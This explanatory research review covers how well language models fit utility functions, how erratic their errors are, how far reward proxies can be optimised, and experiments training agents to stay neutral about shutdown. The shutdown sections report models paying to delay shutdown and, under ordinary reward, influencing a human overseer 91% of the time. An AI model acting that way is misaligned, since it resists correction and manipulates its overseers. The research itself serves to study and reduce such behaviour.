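Recent work on language models has begun to measure how much optimisation a proxy can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a proxy learned from $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. It measures optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, a measure of how far the system's choices have moved from its original ones. For a quantiliser, $K$ is at most $\log(1/q)$, or about 2.3 when $q = 0.1$.

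In this model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the quality of any others. Even if the system could always find the best of those $2M$, that answer's expected quality would grow only as $\sqrt{\log(2M)}$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimisation can't help much and may favour answers that the proxy overrates.

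They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more clearly than the exact formula. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, using 500 times as many comparisons would raise them by only about 40%.

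## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

If the coherence argument is right, the choices of more capable AI systems should fit a single utility function better than those of less capable ones. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

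In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each prompt, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the two options.

There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes, so they asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The chance that the model picks $x$ rather than $y$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

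$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}.$$

For example, if a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

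| Property | How they measured it | Change in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Average confidence of the choices | Rose |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | Fell, to below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | Accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fit | Rose |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Fell |
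| Acting on the utilities | Share of free-form answers that named the option with the highest utility | Rose, to over 60% in the largest models |

The result on cycles is strong, given that a model choosing at random between the two options in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

The result on lotteries is informative because it compares two measures of utility that needn't agree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities by offering gambles, while this method measures them by how reliably the model prefers one outcome to another. The two measures came closer together in larger models, even when the model had to work out the probabilities for itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

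The result on completeness is weaker, because a single forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also choose confidently between two options without having any stable view of them.

One of their other results points away from coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums ranging from $500 to $30,000 at delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first few months and more slowly after that, and this curve fitted more capable models better. Suppose money $n$ months away is worth $1/(1+0.1n)$ of its face value:

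| Choice | Value of the earlier $1,000 | Value of $1,080 a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Now or in 1 month | $1,000 | $982 |
| In 12 months or in 13 months | $455 | $470 |

An agent with these values plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind when the smaller one becomes available, which violates dynamic consistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered only choices between money now and money later, so they didn't observe such a reversal, but the curve they fitted implies one.

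The results from Mazeika and colleagues support the prediction that coherence and capability rise together, at least for stated preferences. They give much less support to the coherence argument's explanation, that capable agents avoid waste. Any system that ranks outcomes by a single score will have transitive preferences, even if it copied the score from its training data. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why the utilities of larger models resemble each other. The models may be consistent because the people who wrote the training text mostly agree about which outcomes are better, rather than because inconsistency ever put the models at a disadvantage.

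### Does the order of the options matter?

Preferences would mean little if they changed with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

In close comparisons, the order of the options affected the models' answers. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that utilities predict a model's choices better when those choices are averaged over both orders, so that always answering "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

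That evidence shows that these answers carry little information about the outcomes, but not that the model is indifferent. The model might instead have a preferential gap, or no attitude at all. Language models also favour certain letters when no preference is involved. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a strong bias towards "C" when models write multiple-choice questions, and finds that even leading models fail to draw random samples from simple distributions.

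Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options can also hide the kind of waste that the coherence argument is about. Suppose a model has a kayak, values a horse about equally, and takes whichever option is labelled "A". A trader offers the horse as option A in return for the kayak and a dollar, then offers the kayak as option A in return for the horse and another dollar. If the model's habit of choosing A outweighs a dollar, it ends up with its kayak and two dollars less. Yet the average would show only indifference between the kayak and the horse, which breaks no axiom.

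So correlations between rankings of 500 outcomes can stay high while many close choices flip, because they depend mostly on large differences, such as the one between the kayak and the asteroid. Forecasting what a machine will do requires knowing its individual choices, because it will usually face each decision once, in one format.

The format can also shape what a model learns. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) studies the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and determines what it can see and do. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B separately under six harnesses and measured how far its scores for possible actions were from the optimal scores. Training reduced this error by 69% to 90%, and by as much on tasks held out of training. But the preferences the model learned were specific to the harness it trained with.

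This is evidence of pressure towards good choices, since training rewarded success and the scores moved towards the optimum. It also fits Bales's view that we should expect consistency mainly in situations a machine often encounters. But the model was small, and the preferences were over actions. Such preferences may differ between harnesses simply because the same action has different consequences in each.

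Xu and Rivera looked for traces of training inside a model. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on a single random token. This was meant to mimic the difference between frequent and rare rewards, because they expect rare rewards to require more planning ahead. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of copy from their internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. But predicting one random token doesn't require a model to plan or pursue anything, so the result provides little evidence about goals.

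### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and we use squared distances:

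| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included answering difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and questions about AI safety, as well as fixing software. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

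In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors were much more incoherent in the group with more reasoning.

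A model may reason for longer when it is already unsure, so that doesn't show that longer reasoning causes erratic answers. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The effect of size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

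A larger model can be less erratic overall even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. The larger model's error-incoherence is 67%, compared with 40% for the small one, although its variance is half as large. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

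Error-incoherence also differs from having inconsistent preferences. The coffee drinker whose preferences form a cycle makes the same three choices every time, so her choices have no variance, yet no utility function fits them. An agent with consistent preferences may calculate badly and choose differently each time. An agent that is indifferent between options may also choose at random without making a mistake.

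Bias can also come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. This may be why a model gives the same wrong answer to a physics question every time. The study therefore measures how reliably models do a task someone else has defined, while the axioms concern whether an agent's own preferences are consistent with one another.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe that the training objectives for their tasks were well specified, and they worry that bias would come to dominate if designers specified an objective badly. People who use the coherence argument worry most about badly specified objectives, so the results offer them limited reassurance.

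The study counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which capable systems soon stop wasting anything. Errors can build up over a long series of actions, and an agent with consistent preferences will still waste resources if it carries out its plans erratically. But a capable agent might correct many of these errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. For example, if the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers lowers the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

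### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Other researchers have deliberately trained agents to break the completeness axiom, following Thornley's proposal that agents should have preferential gaps between different shutdown times.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier attempts. On attempt $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

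$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible attempt lengths, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and $m$ is the most coins it could collect in an attempt of that length. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so the agent earns less for repeating a length. Dividing by $m$ removes any advantage from choosing a length that offers more coins.

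Suppose there are two lengths and two attempts, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first attempt earns 1. The second earns 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.05 if it changes. Alternating would be best, but the agent can't remember what it did. It earns a total of 1.95 if it always chooses the same length, compared with an average of slightly over 2 if it tosses a fair coin each time. Thornley and colleagues prove that, when there is more than one attempt, any policy that maximises expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

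They measure these two behaviours separately. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths equally often.

The first experiments used a simple learning algorithm that trained on one grid at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They compared the new reward with an ordinary one that simply counts coins:

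| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new | 0.74 | 0.77 |

For comparison, an agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.74. The agents with the new reward were also more useful on the test grids, although those with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from adapting too closely to the training grids.

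How much an agent loses depends on how usefulness is defined. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the standard measure would be the expected number of coins. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short attempt or one worth 4 in a long attempt. If it chooses each length half the time and always collects the right coin, its usefulness is 1, but it averages 3 instead of 4, a 25% loss if the benchmark is the total value of the coins.

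Thornley, Cullen and their colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which by itself doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Their experiments with language models partly distinguish the two. Cullen and colleagues described grids like these to Llama-3.2-3B and varied the values of the coins. After training with the new reward, the model always took the more valuable coin available for the length it chose, but still chose between lengths almost evenly. If it had been indifferent between the best short and long attempts, making the coin in one of them more valuable should have led it to prefer that attempt.

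### Would these agents pay to delay shutdown?

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests whether this training carries over to a different kind of choice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 prompts, then offered them gambles in which the models could give something up to make shutdown more likely to happen later.

For example, suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 5 points or a long run worth 10, so its expected score is 7.5. It could give up one point, whichever run occurs, to raise the chance of the long run to 90%. The runs would then be worth 4 and 9 points, and its expected score would be 8.5. An agent that maximises its expected score will make this trade. An agent that is neutral about shutdown times should refuse, because the trade makes both the short run and the long run worse.

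| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, before and after training | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.709 → 0.999 |
| Usefulness, before and after training | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.944 → 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |

The training roughly halved the probability of paying, although a fully neutral agent would never pay. Paying was the most likely answer for more than half of the prompts before training and for almost none of them afterwards.

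The later test is better evidence than the earlier one with Llama-3.2-3B, in which the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Models trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with the new reward. But there were only two options, so a model answering at random would also score about 47%. In the later test, both models ended up well below 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B had started below it, so randomness alone can't explain the change.

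In further tests, Qwen3-8B favoured influencing shutdown when this made both the short and the long run better, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to either. Llama-3.1-8B had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would improve both runs, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to be neutral about it.

The researchers scored the later models by reading the probability of each answer directly. In use, software has to turn those probabilities into a choice. If it always picks the most probable answer, a model split 51 to 49 will choose the same length every time. If the model instead has to make the random choice itself, in words, it may show the weaknesses that *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes.

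These experiments bear on whether training for competence removes gaps. The ordinary reward ranks every pair of outcomes by the coins collected, and agents trained with it learned to choose one length every time. Agents trained with the new reward learned to collect coins just as well for a given length while keeping their gaps. In these small settings, the pressure towards complete preferences came from the reward that the designers chose. A harder test would be to train an agent with gaps on long tasks that reward only overall success, and see whether the gaps survive.
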